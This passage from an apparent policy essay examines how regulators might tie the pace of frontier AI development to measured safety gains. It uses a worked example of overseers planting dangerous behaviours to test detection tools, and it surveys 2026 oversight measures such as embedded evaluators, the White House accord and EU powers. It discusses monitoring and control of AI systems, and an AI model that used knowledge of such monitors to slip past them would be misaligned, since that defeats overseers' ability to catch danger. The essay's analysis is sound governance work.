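How a regulator handles small samples matters as much as its choice of r. Suppose overseers plant 100 dangerous behaviours, and their old tools miss 12 while the new tools miss none. If the miss rate stands for the risk per step, h₁ is zero and the formula sets no limit on the pace. But with so few trials, the new tools' true miss rate could be as high as 3% and the old tools' as low as 7%. The regulator can be confident only of a little more than a twofold fall in risk, so with r = 0.5 the pace should rise by about half. Testing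 more behaviours would justify more speed, which gives companies a reason to support thorough testing.

The formula assumes that a faster pace doesn't make each step riskier. In the earlier ten-step example, doubling the pace raised the risk of each step by 60%. If the same happened here, with r = 0.5, risk per year would fall by only a fifth instead of half. The regulator could guard against this by allowing half of the increase, waiting to see its effect, and measuring again before allowing the rest. It would still need the other designs, since the formula doesn't protect time for judgement or slow the pace when a tool stops working.

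Amodei's proposed law could include a number like r. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as wanting to block models that pass capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". If the agency reads "corresponding" as "equal", r is 0. Congress could avoid this by specifying in the law how much the safety improvement must exceed the added danger.

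### Rivals and governments

A developer that keeps part of a gain as safety moves more slowly than an equally well-protected rival that keeps none. How long it can stay ahead depends on its lead and on how much the rule slows it. Suppose it is a year ahead, measured at the rival's pace. The rival catches up after five years if the rule holds the leader to 80% of that pace, and after two years if the rule holds it to half.

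Amodei also wants to extend that lead by slowing foreign rivals. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (The National, 2026) reports that he asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act to tighten controls on chips and the equipment that makes them. He would combine these with domestic rules and blocks on China's remote access to data centres. The combination is coherent, but it may make a treaty harder to reach. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook" and that Trump also refused it.

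Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support, even among American companies. A rule that lets the pace rise with measured safety is probably easier for rivals to accept than a flat cap, because each gains some speed from it, but it would not restrain a rival that refuses to sign.

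A government can use up a safety gain without any company moving faster, by cutting the regulator's staff or imposing deadlines. A rule about developers' pace would not catch this until the measured risk rose. A required minimum of human review time per file would expose a staff cut sooner, because a regulator with fewer staff hours could decide fewer files. Congress could repeal that minimum, but only openly, whereas at present a regulator can spend less time on each file without any such step.

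### What exists in late 2026

| Measure | What it provides | Does it limit pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders who check a company's safety practices from inside | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Transparency and audits | No |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Power to demand changes to a model or take it off the market | Only for the model concerned |
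| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | A request for an international framework | Not unless governments act on it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay | A pause before a company's own next step | Yes, for one company, while it chooses |

Embedded evaluators come closest to providing the independent measurement that a pace rule needs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's claim that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. They are already at work at Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised to match the commitment. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither Altman nor Elon Musk, who also voiced support, endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluators have not received the full employee-like access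 that companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator with full access but no power to slow the company would improve oversight, which might make the company more comfortable going faster.

The White House accord of 29 September has the same limitation, and less force. Under the one-page document, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI commit to four layers of control. Companies monitor their models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and a committee of the board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so two companies could pass quite different audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, though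 the signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

A June executive order created a process for the government to examine frontier models before their release, but that process is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm adds that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027.

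Amodei groups Illinois's audit law, SB 315, with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as transparency legislation. Such laws are meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. This information would help a regulator estimate h₀ and h₁, but a company can disclose everything and still release models as quickly as it likes.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and require its provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, so it could stop a dangerous model in Europe, which no American audit can do. But the Act doesn't limit how many acceptable models a company may release in a year or how large an advance each may be, and a company whose model was blocked could start training the next one.

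In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, employees of AI companies ask Washington for a limit on pace. Axios reports that the signatories come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and that OpenAI helped shape the wording. Their request could lead to a treaty with a cap or a risk target, but the letter itself is not binding.

Only Anthropic's November measures slow a company down without a government order. The company says it used the training delay to move people to security work and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This improved safety without adding speed, at least so far. But Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Anthropic alone decides whether the better security will later become a reason to train the next model faster.
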